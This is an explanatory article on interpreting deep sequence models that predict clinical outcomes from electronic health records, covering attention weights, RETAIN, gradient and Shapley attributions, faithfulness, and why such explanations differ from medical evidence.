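# Interpreting deep sequence models that predict clinical outcomes, and whether their explanations count as medical evidence

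## Patient records, sequence models and what an explanation can claim

An electronic health record is a hospital's stored history of a patient's diagnoses, measurements, drugs, procedures and notes, each with its time. A sequence model is a neural network that reads such a record in time order and computes the chance of an outcome, such as death in hospital, sepsis or heart failure. The model uses thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and a clinician can't tell from inspecting them why one patient scored higher than another. Researchers therefore compute explanations, usually attributions, which are scores for how much each input (one variable at one time) contributed to one prediction. Some readers treat high attributions as findings about disease, others accept them only as descriptions of the model, and some doubt that they describe even the model correctly.

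### The record as a sequence

Most experiments on this question use MIMIC, a family of open databases of intensive care records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The family began with a collection covering just over 90 patients and grew to more than 40,000 with MIMIC-III, released in 2015 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Version 3.1 of its successor, MIMIC-IV, holds 94,458 intensive care stays of 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). To protect privacy, the curators shift each patient's dates by a random amount, but they preserve the order of events and the intervals between them.

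The table shows an invented stay, cut down to a few hours and variables. A dash means that staff recorded nothing.

| Hour | Heart rate (per minute) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Temperature (°C) | Blood pH | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 118 | 37.9 | 7.36 | antibiotic started |
| 8 | 104 | 109 | – | – | – |
| 14 | 110 | – | 38.6 | – | – |
| 20 | 122 | 82 | – | – | – |
| 21 | 124 | 85 | – | 7.27 | noradrenaline started (raises blood pressure) |
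| 34 | 108 | 101 | 38.1 | – | – |
| 48 | 99 | 112 | – | 7.34 | – |

The task is to predict from these 48 hours whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used benchmark that sets the same task on MIMIC-III with 17 variables. The benchmark covers 21,139 stays, 13.23% of which ended in death.

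Real records have as many gaps as the invented one. In the MIMIC-III data behind *Modeling Irregularly Sampled Clinical Time Series* (2018), staff recorded systolic pressure 0.59 times an hour on average, and pH was missing at 96% of the time stamps. The gaps are also not random. Johnson and colleagues show one patient whose temperature readings cluster at the start of the stay because staff were actively controlling the patient's temperature then. The presence of a reading alone can therefore give a model information about what clinicians suspected or were doing.

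A network needs a number in every cell, so Harutyunyan and colleagues divide time into regular steps, keep the last reading in each step, and fill any gap with the previous value or, if there is none, a preset normal value. A separate flag shows whether each value was measured or filled in. For the invented patient, the input at hour 20 would combine new heart rate and blood pressure readings with a temperature from hour 14 and a pH from hour 1.

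Many newer models skip the grid and treat each event as a token, the way a language model treats words. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, describe models that learn by predicting the next event in a patient's history. A common method joins all patients' records into one long stream and cuts training windows from it, which lets the model draw on events from a different patient whose records are nearby in the stream. When Placidi and colleagues changed only how they composed these sequences, performance improved on four MIMIC-IV tasks, with a relative gain of 9.3% in F1, a measure of classification accuracy.

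### From the record to a risk score

A recurrent network works through the record one step at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at every step from the new inputs and the previous state:

hₜ = LSTM(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the input at hour t, hₜ is the hidden state after that hour, and LSTM (long short-term memory) is a common type of recurrent network. At each update, the LSTM computes "gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1. One gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, another how much new content to add, and a third how much of the memory to pass on as the hidden state. In the simplest design, the hidden state after hour 48 goes to a final layer, which turns it into a probability, such as 0.31.

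This design has a weakness, since whatever happened at hour 1 must survive 47 updates to affect the result. An attention layer gives the final layer access to every hidden state. In the basic form that Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, set out, the model multiplies each hidden state by a learned set of weights w to get a score sₜ = w·hₜ. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the model uses these attention weights to average the hidden states:

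αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

c = Σₜ αₜhₜ

Suppose there were only hours 8, 20 and 34, with scores of 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the attention weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The summary c, which now feeds the final layer, consists mostly of the hidden state at hour 20. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, drops the recurrent update and stacks many attention layers. Each position takes a weighted average over other positions, and the next layer averages those averages.

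A model computes attention weights as part of making its prediction. Saliency methods produce attributions from a trained model, either by altering its inputs or by using gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a very small amount. The oldest gradient method takes the absolute value of the gradient for each input. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* that this hides whether the input pushed the score up or down. A gradient is also only reliable for small changes. If it is −0.004 per mmHg for the pressure at hour 20, then one extra mmHg lowers the risk score by about 0.004, but an extra 40 mmHg won't necessarily lower it by 0.16.

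The usual measure of how well these models predict is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Perioperative risk scores* defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than one who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the MIMIC-III benchmark, the best network's AUROC for recognising diagnoses ranged from 0.68 for ordinary high blood pressure to 0.91 for acute stroke and related conditions. Because AUROC measures only ranking, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends also assessing calibration (of patients given a 10% risk, about 10% should have the outcome) and clinical utility. None of these measures shows which inputs a model used, because two models can rank patients equally well from different parts of the record.

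### Why a weight on hour 20 is not a weight on the measurement at hour 20

The attention weight of 0.67 in the example belongs to h₂₀, which depends on x₂₀ and h₁₉. Because h₁₉ depends in turn on x₁₉ and h₁₈, and so on back to admission, the weight applies to a summary of the first twenty hours. It may be high because of the fever at hour 14. The low pressure at hour 20 feeds every later state, so part of its influence is attributed to hour 34. The weight also does not separate blood pressure from heart rate. *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data* (2019) explains that, in forecasting generally, attention over hidden states gives a biased measure of any one variable's importance because those states encode all the input variables.

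The strength of the mixing in practice has to be measured. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs with attention on 12 text datasets, two of them built from MIMIC, and measured how closely the hidden states within a text point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. Average similarity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets. It was 0.46 and 0.61 for the two MIMIC tasks (telling chronic from acute anaemia, and detecting diabetes), compared with 0.02 for random vectors. If the hidden states are nearly alike, so are all weighted averages of them, and the researchers found that randomly shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions little. When they added a penalty for similar states during training, similarity fell below 0.1 on both MIMIC tasks and accuracy changed little (from 88.5% to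 90.1% for anaemia and from 92.3% to 92.0% for diabetes). Heavy mixing thus seems to result from ordinary training, and a designer can reduce it with little loss of accuracy, at least on text.

Transformers also mix information across positions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much of each position's state in the language model BERT came from the word at that position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. However, the word usually remained the largest single contributor to its own position, and a simple linear mapping could recover 93% of the words from the last layer. An attention weight may therefore point to roughly the right place, but it is a poor measure of how much the input there mattered. Brunner and colleagues also proved that when a sequence is longer than an internal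 width of the attention layer (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output. A hospital stay recorded as 48 hourly steps would fall under that limit, but one recorded as several hundred event tokens would not. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019), which looks for grammar in transformer attention, warns that the layer after attention can mix the averages again or ignore some of them.

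Clinical work has often overlooked the difference between a model's hidden states and the visits' own inputs. *Obesity Prediction with EHR Data* (2019) computes softmax scores from the hidden states of an LSTM and presents them as the importance of the patient's visits. RETAIN, an attention model designed for health records, applies its weights to the visits' own inputs to limit this problem.

### Three readings of one sentence

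An explanation of the invented patient's score might be "low blood pressure at hour 20 drove the risk score". Readers can interpret this in three ways, and each interpretation needs a different kind of test.

| Reading | What it asserts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the model | With another pressure entered at hour 20, the model would have returned a different score | Change the entry and run the model again |
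| Claim about association | Patients with low pressure at this stage die in hospital more often than others | Compare death rates in patient records, preferably from several hospitals |
| Claim about cause | Raising the pressure at hour 20 would have lowered this patient's risk of death | A randomised trial, or an observational study that deals with confounding |

Testing whether a patient's blood pressure affected a model's prediction requires only a computer, but the test must specify which other pressure to compare it with. Attribution methods compare the prediction for the patient, f(x), with the prediction for a baseline input, f(x′), which can be a reference patient or value, and divide the difference among the input features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common baselines as all zeros, the population average, or patients drawn from the training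 data, and concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. An all-zero baseline can be odd for clinical data. In raw units it represents a patient with no blood pressure, but after the standardisation used in the MIMIC-III benchmark it represents the average patient.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that an explanation can reflect associations in the data rather than how the model uses its inputs. It compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by revealing them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one shifts the expected output. One version fills in the unrevealed inputs with values from the whole population, and the other uses values from people who resemble this person on the inputs already revealed. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year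 mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index (BMI). The first version gave BMI no credit, while the second gave it some because BMI is correlated with inputs that the model did use. Neither calculation is wrong, but anyone who takes the second as an account of the model will wrongly conclude that it used BMI.

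Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the version that suits the purpose, and for discovery in biology they prefer the one that follows the data. In their test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and that version identified more of the 40 than the other did. But they simulated the response using only those genes and random noise, so no hidden factor could mislead either method, as one could in hospital data.

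The claim about cause is vulnerable to confounding, a link between a finding and an outcome that arises because a third factor influences both. A severe infection can lower the invented patient's blood pressure and damage the lungs and kidneys by other routes. Low pressure would then predict death very well even if raising it with a drug did nothing for survival. Treatment also obscures the effect of low pressure. Staff started noradrenaline an hour after the pressure fell, as they would for most such patients, so the records contain few people whose low pressure went untreated. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers seldom state and the data seldom meet.

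Readers can easily mistake an explanation of a model's output for an explanation of the patient's outcome. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu quote with approval the idea that a more interpretable system makes it easier to identify cause and effect between its inputs and outputs. Taken literally, this is about how changing an input changes the system's output. Their example is a model that highlights heart rate trends before a heart attack, and a clinician could easily take the highlighted trend for a cause of the attack.

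### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Researchers judge explanations by several properties, which they have often confused. Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model used. If the explanation ranks the blood pressure at hour 20 first, but changing it from 82 to 120 leaves the score at 0.31, the explanation is unfaithful. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what clinicians expect. Low blood pressure in a feverish patient is a highly plausible reason for concern, even if the model relied instead on the flag recording that someone had ordered a pH test.

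Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithfully it describes the model, because a convincing but false explanation may be worse than none when much depends on the decision. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust and would perform better, although the highlights describe nothing in the model. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also warns that convincing but false explanations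 could spread false knowledge among their users.

An explanation is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model, changes the explanation method or slightly changes the patient's data. If the blood pressure at hour 20 had been 83 instead of 82, and the score had stayed at 0.31 but the top-ranked input had switched from blood pressure to temperature, the explanation would be unstable. Jacovi and Goldberg treat such a switch as a sign of unfaithfulness because they assume that a model uses similar reasoning when similar inputs produce similar outputs. But a stable explanation is not necessarily faithful, since a method that always named the patient's age would be stable but uninformative.

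No explanation much simpler than the network can be faithful in every detail, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue for grading faithfulness rather than labeling explanations faithful or unfaithful. The degree of faithfulness remains difficult to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still depend on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Most of these proxies measure how much the prediction changes when researchers remove the top-ranked inputs or keep only those.

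### What clinicians mean by evidence

In medicine, "evidence" usually means studies of patients, together with what physiology makes credible. In an observational study, researchers follow people through ordinary care and compare those who had a finding or treatment with those who did not. Such a study can establish an association and, with careful adjustment, support a causal claim, although an unrecorded factor may still explain the difference. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, such as a higher or lower blood pressure target, so unrecorded factors tend to balance between the groups. A known mechanism, such as organs failing when the pressure is too low to push blood through them, makes a causal claim easier to believe. But it does not show that a particular treatment helps, and treatments with a convincing mechanism have failed in trials. Formal grading schemes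 weigh these sources by how well they rule out other explanations.

An attribution from a model trained on MIMIC is based on records of ordinary care at one hospital, so it is subject to the same confounding as an observational study of those records. It also depends on the fitted network. Researchers who run an observational study of low blood pressure have to define what counts as low, choose a comparison group and decide which confounders to adjust for. An attribution alone includes no comparison group of patients and no adjustment aimed at a causal question.

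## The view that attention weights show what the model relied on

Defenders of attention argue that attention weights are more direct evidence of what a model relied on than the output of a saliency method, because the model computes the weights while making its prediction. They add that obtaining the weights therefore takes almost no extra computation. Hidden states mix information from different inputs, which is a problem for this argument, but a designer can apply the weights to something other than hidden states.

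Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *RETAIN* to match the accuracy of an ordinary recurrent network while letting a clinician trace each prediction to individual codes at individual visits. Their model remains the strongest case for the view that attention weights show what a model relied on.

### The five steps of RETAIN

In a standard attention model, a recurrent network summarises the visits and a simpler calculation on those summaries produces the weights. RETAIN (short for "reverse time attention") instead uses recurrent networks only to produce the weights, which it applies to a simple transformation of each visit's own codes.

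The input xⱼ for visit j is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each possible diagnosis, drug or procedure code. A 1 means staff recorded the code at that visit. To make a prediction after visit i, the model takes five steps.

1. **Embedding:** vⱼ = W_emb xⱼ. The matrix W_emb has one column of learned numbers for each code, so vⱼ is the sum of the columns for the codes recorded at visit j.
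2. **Visit weights:** a recurrent network reads the embeddings from the latest visit back to the first and produces a hidden state gⱼ for each. The model computes a score eⱼ = w_α·gⱼ + b_α, and a softmax over all the scores gives the visit weights α₁, …, αᵢ.
3. **Variable weights:** a second recurrent network, also running backwards, produces hidden states hⱼ, and βⱼ = tanh(W_β hⱼ + b_β). The tanh function keeps every number between −1 and 1. There is one such number for each coordinate of vⱼ.
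4. **Context vector:** c = Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ), where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.
5. **Prediction:** for a single outcome such as heart failure, the risk is sigmoid(Wc + b), where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability.

Choi and colleagues compare the backward reading to a doctor who starts from the patient's current state and works back through the record. The networks also read backwards so that the first visit's score can change as new visits arrive. If they read forwards, that visit would get the same score e₁ at every later prediction.

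The name "variable weights" is slightly misleading, because β applies to coordinates of the embedding, and each coordinate can depend on many codes. A clinician therefore cannot tell from α or β alone how much a diagnosis mattered. To measure this, the researchers combine α and β with the other parts of the model.

### From weights to contributions

The quantity Wc + b, before the sigmoid, is the log-odds of the outcome (the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk). Inserting step 4 and then step 1 gives

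Wc + b = Σⱼ αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ) + b

= Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) xⱼₖ + b

where W_emb[:,k] is the column for code k. Each term in the double sum belongs to one code at one visit, and Choi and colleagues define it as that code's contribution:

ω = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) xⱼₖ

The second line follows from the first only because the embedding is linear. Since vⱼ is a sum of columns, multiplying each column separately by β, W and α gives the same total. If vⱼ were the hidden state of a recurrent network, it would also contain information from earlier visits. If it came from a nonlinear layer applied to one visit at a time, the total would still divide exactly among visits, but not among the codes within each visit. In RETAIN, the contributions and the constant b add up exactly to the log-odds.

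An invented patient with two visits shows why this matters. Let W = (1, 1) and b = −1.5.

| Visit | Code | α | β | Embedding of the code | Contribution ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skin disorder | 0.1 | (0.2, 0.2) | (1, 0) | 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.02 |
| 2 | Heart valve disease | 0.9 | (0.5, −0.5) | (2, 0) | 0.9 × 1 = +0.90 |
| 2 | Anticoagulant (prevents blood clots) | 0.9 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 |

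The contributions sum to 0.47, the log-odds are −1.03, and the predicted risk is 26%. Valve disease and the anticoagulant both have a weight of 0.9, but one raises the score and the other lowers it. Someone who saw only α would know that visit 2 mattered but could not tell which code mattered or in which direction.

The sum is exact for the prediction the model made, but it does not give the prediction the model would make for a changed record. The formula for ω holds α and β fixed, but both depend on the inputs through the two recurrent networks. Suppose someone deletes the anticoagulant from visit 2. With the weights fixed, the log-odds rise by 0.45 and the risk goes from 26% to 36%. But the recurrent networks would recompute α and β from the altered record. If visit 2 then gets a weight of 0.6 and visit 1 a weight of 0.4, with β unchanged, the log-odds rise by only 0.21, less than half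 of what the contribution implied, and the risk is 31%.

A contribution ω is also measured against a baseline of xⱼₖ = 0. A code that staff did not record has this value and contributes nothing, so ω compares the record with one that lacks the code. For a numerical measurement, ω compares the measured value with zero.

### The heart failure study

Choi and colleagues tested the model on records from Sutter Health, a Californian health system, with diagnoses, drugs and procedures grouped into 615 categories. They selected 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 controls matched to them on sex, age and location. The models had to distinguish the two groups using the 18 months of records before the diagnosis (or before the same date, for the controls).

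| Model | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Counts of each code | 0.790 |
| Network with one hidden layer | Counts of each code | 0.826 |
| Recurrent network | Visits in order | 0.8706 |
| Recurrent network, attention on its hidden states | Visits in order | 0.862 |
| The same, with weights from a backward network | Visits in order | 0.872 |
| RETAIN | Visits in order | 0.8705 |

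The estimates have standard deviations of about 0.01, so the last four models perform about equally well. On these data, weighting the visits' codes instead of hidden states did not measurably reduce accuracy. The gap of 0.08 between RETAIN and logistic regression is less informative, since logistic regression received only counts. A network with one hidden layer, given the same counts, closes nearly half of the gap.

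The result does not hold everywhere. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GARLIC*, trained RETAIN on three sets of intensive care records with irregular measurements and many gaps. At predicting death, it matched three simple recurrent networks on one dataset (0.83, against 0.82 to 0.84) and scored slightly below all three on MIMIC-III (0.82, against 0.83 to 0.88). At predicting sepsis, it scored 0.78, while they scored 0.88 or 0.89. The linear embedding may suit lists of diagnosis codes better than vital signs, where the meaning of one value often depends on the others.

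To illustrate RETAIN's explanations, Choi and colleagues picked one patient with heart failure from the test set. The patient's early visits concerned a skin disorder, a benign growth and the removal of a skin lesion, and later visits concerned an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN gave the patient a risk of 0.2474. The skin codes contributed little to this prediction and the recent heart codes contributed most. The researchers describe this as expected, so they judged the explanation plausible, but this doesn't show that it is faithful to the model.

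They then reversed the order of the visits, putting the heart problems first and the skin problems last. The predicted risk fell to 9.0%, and the heart codes still contributed positively, but by less. This test of the model's behaviour shows that its prediction for this patient depended heavily on order. Logistic regression on counts would have predicted the same risk for both orders.

The reversal also shows the limits of ω. Step 4 is a sum, so the order of its terms does not matter, and reversing the record would have changed nothing if each visit had kept its α and β. The whole drop from 25% to 9% therefore came through the two recurrent networks that produce these weights. The contribution formula gives exactly how much valve disease added at its last visit, given the weights, but it does not explain how the sequence of events produced them. Choi and colleagues also added two heart drugs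 to the record and took the slightly lower predicted risk as a sign that the treatment helps. That is a claim about patients and needs other evidence.

### Reading the weights without the rest of the model

Several later teams kept the attention weights and left out the calculation that gives contributions a sign. Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, objected that RETAIN needed this additional calculation to identify important variables, and placed attention directly on the inputs instead. They used 56,841 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and up to 14 days of each stay. For each of 225 variables k, the model takes the 14 daily values xₖ and computes

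aₖ = softmax(Wₖxₖ)

yₖ = aₖ ⊙ xₖ

The weighted values yₖ then go into an LSTM, which predicts sepsis, heart attack or treatment with the antibiotic vancomycin on each day. The models reached AUROCs of 0.876 for sepsis, 0.823 for heart attack and 0.833 for vancomycin when predicting the next day's events.

The weights apply to measured values, which do not mix in information from earlier days. But the softmax makes each variable's weights sum to 1 over the stay, so a variable that the LSTM ignored completely would still receive the same total weight as the most useful one. The weights can show on which day a variable counted most, but they are a poor basis for ranking variables. Kaji and colleagues nonetheless list the variable with the highest weight on each day as the most influential.

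They also acknowledge that the weights don't show whether a variable raised or lowered the predicted risk. They suggest that warfarin, which prevents clots, received high weights in the sepsis model because doctors withhold it during severe infections, and that lisinopril and furosemide did because doctors often give them to patients whose blood pressure has dropped from sepsis. The second suggestion is hard to accept, because both drugs would lower blood pressure further. Since the weights have no sign, a high weight on a drug could be explained equally well by doctors giving it or stopping it.

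The highest weights often fell on decisions clinicians had already made. For a patient with a heart attack, the attention map highlighted nitroglycerin, a standard treatment. For a patient with sepsis, it highlighted the antibiotic ceftriaxone and ranitidine, a stomach drug that hospitals give to many severely ill patients. Kaji and colleagues conclude that models of this kind would mostly repeat clinicians' earlier assessments. This is some of the best evidence that attention maps are useful, because they exposed a weakness in the model that the AUROC did not show, though they did not establish anything about sepsis.

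Low weights on the maps can also mislead. The heart attack model gave little weight to age and earlier heart disease, although both are known risk factors. The researchers explain that they trained this model only on patients who had a heart attack during their stay, so such factors could not distinguish one patient from another.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, drew stronger clinical conclusions from attention weights. Their model, which is not a sequence model, computes one softmax weight for each of 105 features of a patient with heart failure, multiplies the features by the weights and predicts readmission within a year. With 736 patients, it reached an AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.684 for logistic regression. The researchers call the highly weighted features personal risk factors and propose using them to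 tailor treatment. They say that one patient's weight of 0.024 on calcium channel blockers, a class of blood pressure drugs, agrees with guidelines that warn against the drugs in some patients with heart failure. Softmax weights are positive whether a feature raises or lowers the score, so this agreement cannot confirm that the model had learned of any harm from the drugs.

### Whose attention was on display

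*Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) is a much-cited demonstration. A team led from Google trained networks on almost everything in the records of 216,221 hospital stays at two American academic centres. Predictions of death in hospital, made 24 hours after admission, had AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.93. The paper includes the timeline of a woman with metastatic breast cancer, whose record held 175,639 items. Her predicted risk of death was 19.9%, compared with 9.3% from a conventional score, and she died ten days after admission. The highlighted text mentions fluid and infection around the lungs, antibiotics, a chest drain and a nurse's assessment that she was at high risk of pressure ulcers.

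The highlights came from an attention model whose design makes its weights easier to interpret. The model takes a weighted average of the items' embeddings, basing each weight on the item and how long ago staff entered it, and a further network turns this average into a prediction. No recurrent network comes before the weights, so each one belongs to a single item.

The highlights and the reported accuracy come from different models. The AUROCs are for an ensemble that averages the predictions of an LSTM, the attention model and a network built on simple yes-or-no rules. For the timeline, Rajkomar and colleagues used attention models trained separately on each type of data, such as notes or drug orders. In the appendix to their preprint, *Scalable and accurate deep learning for electronic health records* (2018), they state that they retrained these models for visualization only and that the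 models perform differently from the full ones at prediction. They also spread high attention scores onto neighbouring words to make the display easier to read.

The researchers retrained because records are redundant. An order for noradrenaline and a nurse's note of its infusion rate contain much the same information, and the researchers write that a model could attend to either one arbitrarily. A low weight on the drug order would then not mean that the drug was irrelevant, even to the prediction. Training a separate model for each data type prevents the notes from displacing the drug orders, but the result describes several smaller models, none of which had access to the whole record. The team wrote in the preprint's abstract that their explanations highlight "evidence in the patient's chart". In the published abstract they wrote of identifying relevant information, and they presented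 the case as a proof of concept.

### Newer attention models

Designers have continued to move the weights closer to quantities that clinicians recognise. In *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series*, Kuznetsova, Pace and colleagues (2023) group measurements by organ system and compute a separate embedding for each group at each time step. They can then use attention to combine these embeddings before the sequence model runs. A weight then refers to, say, the circulatory measurements at one hour, but it doesn't show which of those measurements mattered, because the group's embedding has already combined them.

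GARLIC (Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of the same idea to intensive care data. It fills each gap in a signal, such as heart rate, with the last reading, moved closer to the signal's average as time passes. For each signal, an attention layer summarises a short window of recent steps, and a learned graph passes information between related signals. A second attention layer weights the signals at each step, a recurrent network processes the results, and a third attention layer weights the time steps. On all three datasets, GARLIC had the highest AUROC of the 16 models compared, with 0.864 and 0.901 for death in hospital on two datasets and 0.910 for sepsis on the third.

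To explain a prediction, Wang and colleagues multiply the signal weights by the time weights and trace the product back through the graph and the short windows. If a value that the model filled in receives credit, they divide that credit equally among the real readings of the same signal. The final scores are not fully consistent with the model's forward computation, although Wang and colleagues say they are. The time weights apply to states of the recurrent network, which already contain information from earlier steps, and the calculation does not trace that mixing back. It also leaves out the final layer, so the scores do not reliably show whether a reading raised or lowered the prediction.

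Their evidence is stronger than a few convincing pictures. They ranked the readings by score, kept only the top half, the bottom half or a random half for each patient, and trained a new model on those readings. The table gives AUROCs for two datasets from public prediction contests, PhysioNet 2012 (death in hospital) and PhysioNet 2019 (sepsis).

| Readings kept | RETAIN, 2012 | GARLIC, 2012 | RETAIN, 2019 | GARLIC, 2019 |
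|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.910 |
| Top half | 0.770 | 0.856 | 0.747 | 0.880 |
| Random half | 0.729 | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.847 |
| Bottom half | 0.762 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.825 |

GARLIC's ranking clearly separates informative readings from uninformative ones. RETAIN's barely does so on the 2012 data, where the half it ranked lowest was almost as useful as the half it ranked highest. But both results come from newly trained models, and if two readings carry the same information, a new model can use the one that the original did not. The choice of which readings to keep also came from a model trained to predict the outcome, so the pattern of gaps may itself have given the new model some information about each patient's risk. The test is therefore stronger evidence of where predictive information lies in the record than of what the original model used.

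### Weighting attention by its effect

Defenders of attention now often concede that raw weights are not enough to show what a model relied on. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defends attention "when leveraged properly", meaning multiplied by gradients. Jimeng Sun co-authored both this paper and RETAIN.

The method addresses a difficulty specific to transformers. Each attention layer has several heads, which are sets of attention weights that the model computes in parallel, and some heads affect the output far more than others. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, argue that simply averaging the heads therefore distorts the result. For each layer they compute

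Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here A is a head's table of attention weights, ∇A = ∂y/∂A is the gradient of the output y for the chosen outcome with respect to each weight, and ⁺ means that negative products are set to zero. Suppose one head gives a low blood pressure reading a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.5, and another gives it 0.8 with a gradient of −0.2. The products are 0.30 and −0.16. The second is set to zero, so the average is 0.15. A plain average of the two weights would be 0.70, with more than half of it coming from the second head, where a larger weight would lower the output.

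The method then has to combine the layers. Chefer and colleagues start with a table R in which each position is relevant only to itself (the identity matrix I) and update it at every layer:

R ← R + Ā·R

After two layers this gives R = I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁. The final term covers indirect routes, in which the first layer carries information from a blood pressure reading to a later event and the second layer carries it on from there. The row of R for the position the model predicts from gives a score to every event in the record. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) described an earlier version of the method, which multiplied the gradients by relevance scores obtained by passing the prediction backwards through the network. Using the attention weights instead made the method simpler and applicable to more kinds of transformer.

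In RETAIN, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to αⱼ, with β fixed, is W(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ). Multiplying it by αⱼ gives the sum of the contributions ω of all codes at visit j. For visit 2 of the invented patient, the raw weight is 0.9 and the gradient is 0.5, so the product is 0.45, which is the sum of the code contributions 0.90 and −0.45. Gradient-weighted attention extends this multiplication by the gradient, which Kaji and colleagues had tried to do without, to transformers, but it does not keep RETAIN's exact additive breakdown of the log-odds.

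The method removes negative products, which hides whatever lowered the score, so a user who wants to see protective findings has to repeat the calculation for the opposite outcome. The gradients describe the effect of small changes in the attention weights. Like ω, the formula gives an input no credit for having altered those weights. Chefer and colleagues developed the method for models of images and text, so its value for patient records has to be tested on clinical data.

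Current practice also varies. *HealthCAT* (2026), a transformer for data from wearable sensors, combines attention weights with scores that link each time step to the predicted class. To simplify the calculation, it averages the weights over all heads in each layer, the shortcut that Chefer and colleagues warned against in 2021.

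## The view that explanations should be computed from the model's response to its inputs

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that an input to an LSTM with attention can affect the prediction through the memory cell and the recurrent state as well as through attention. They and others therefore treat the model as a function from inputs to outputs, and hold that an explanation should depend only on how the output responds when the inputs change.

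These explanations are computed after training (post hoc) and need no special layers, so the same method can explain a recurrent network, a transformer or a logistic regression. Some methods need only the model's predictions. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) wanted such a method because they could sometimes access a model only through an interface that returned its scores.

To see how the methods differ, suppose a model's output is f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is how far a patient's lactate has risen (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and x₂ is how far the blood pressure has dropped. On both scales, 0 is normal and 1 is this patient's current value. The patient is at (1, 1), so the output is 1, but it would be 0 if either value were normal.

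### Axioms for attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would separate an explanation method's faults from the model's faults or from the side effects of altering the data. They therefore started from axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the patient and the baseline differ in one input and get different scores, that input gets a non-zero attribution |
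| Dummy | An input that never affects the output gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two models that return the same output for every possible input get the same attributions |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the patient's score minus the baseline's |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs |
| Symmetry | Two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions |

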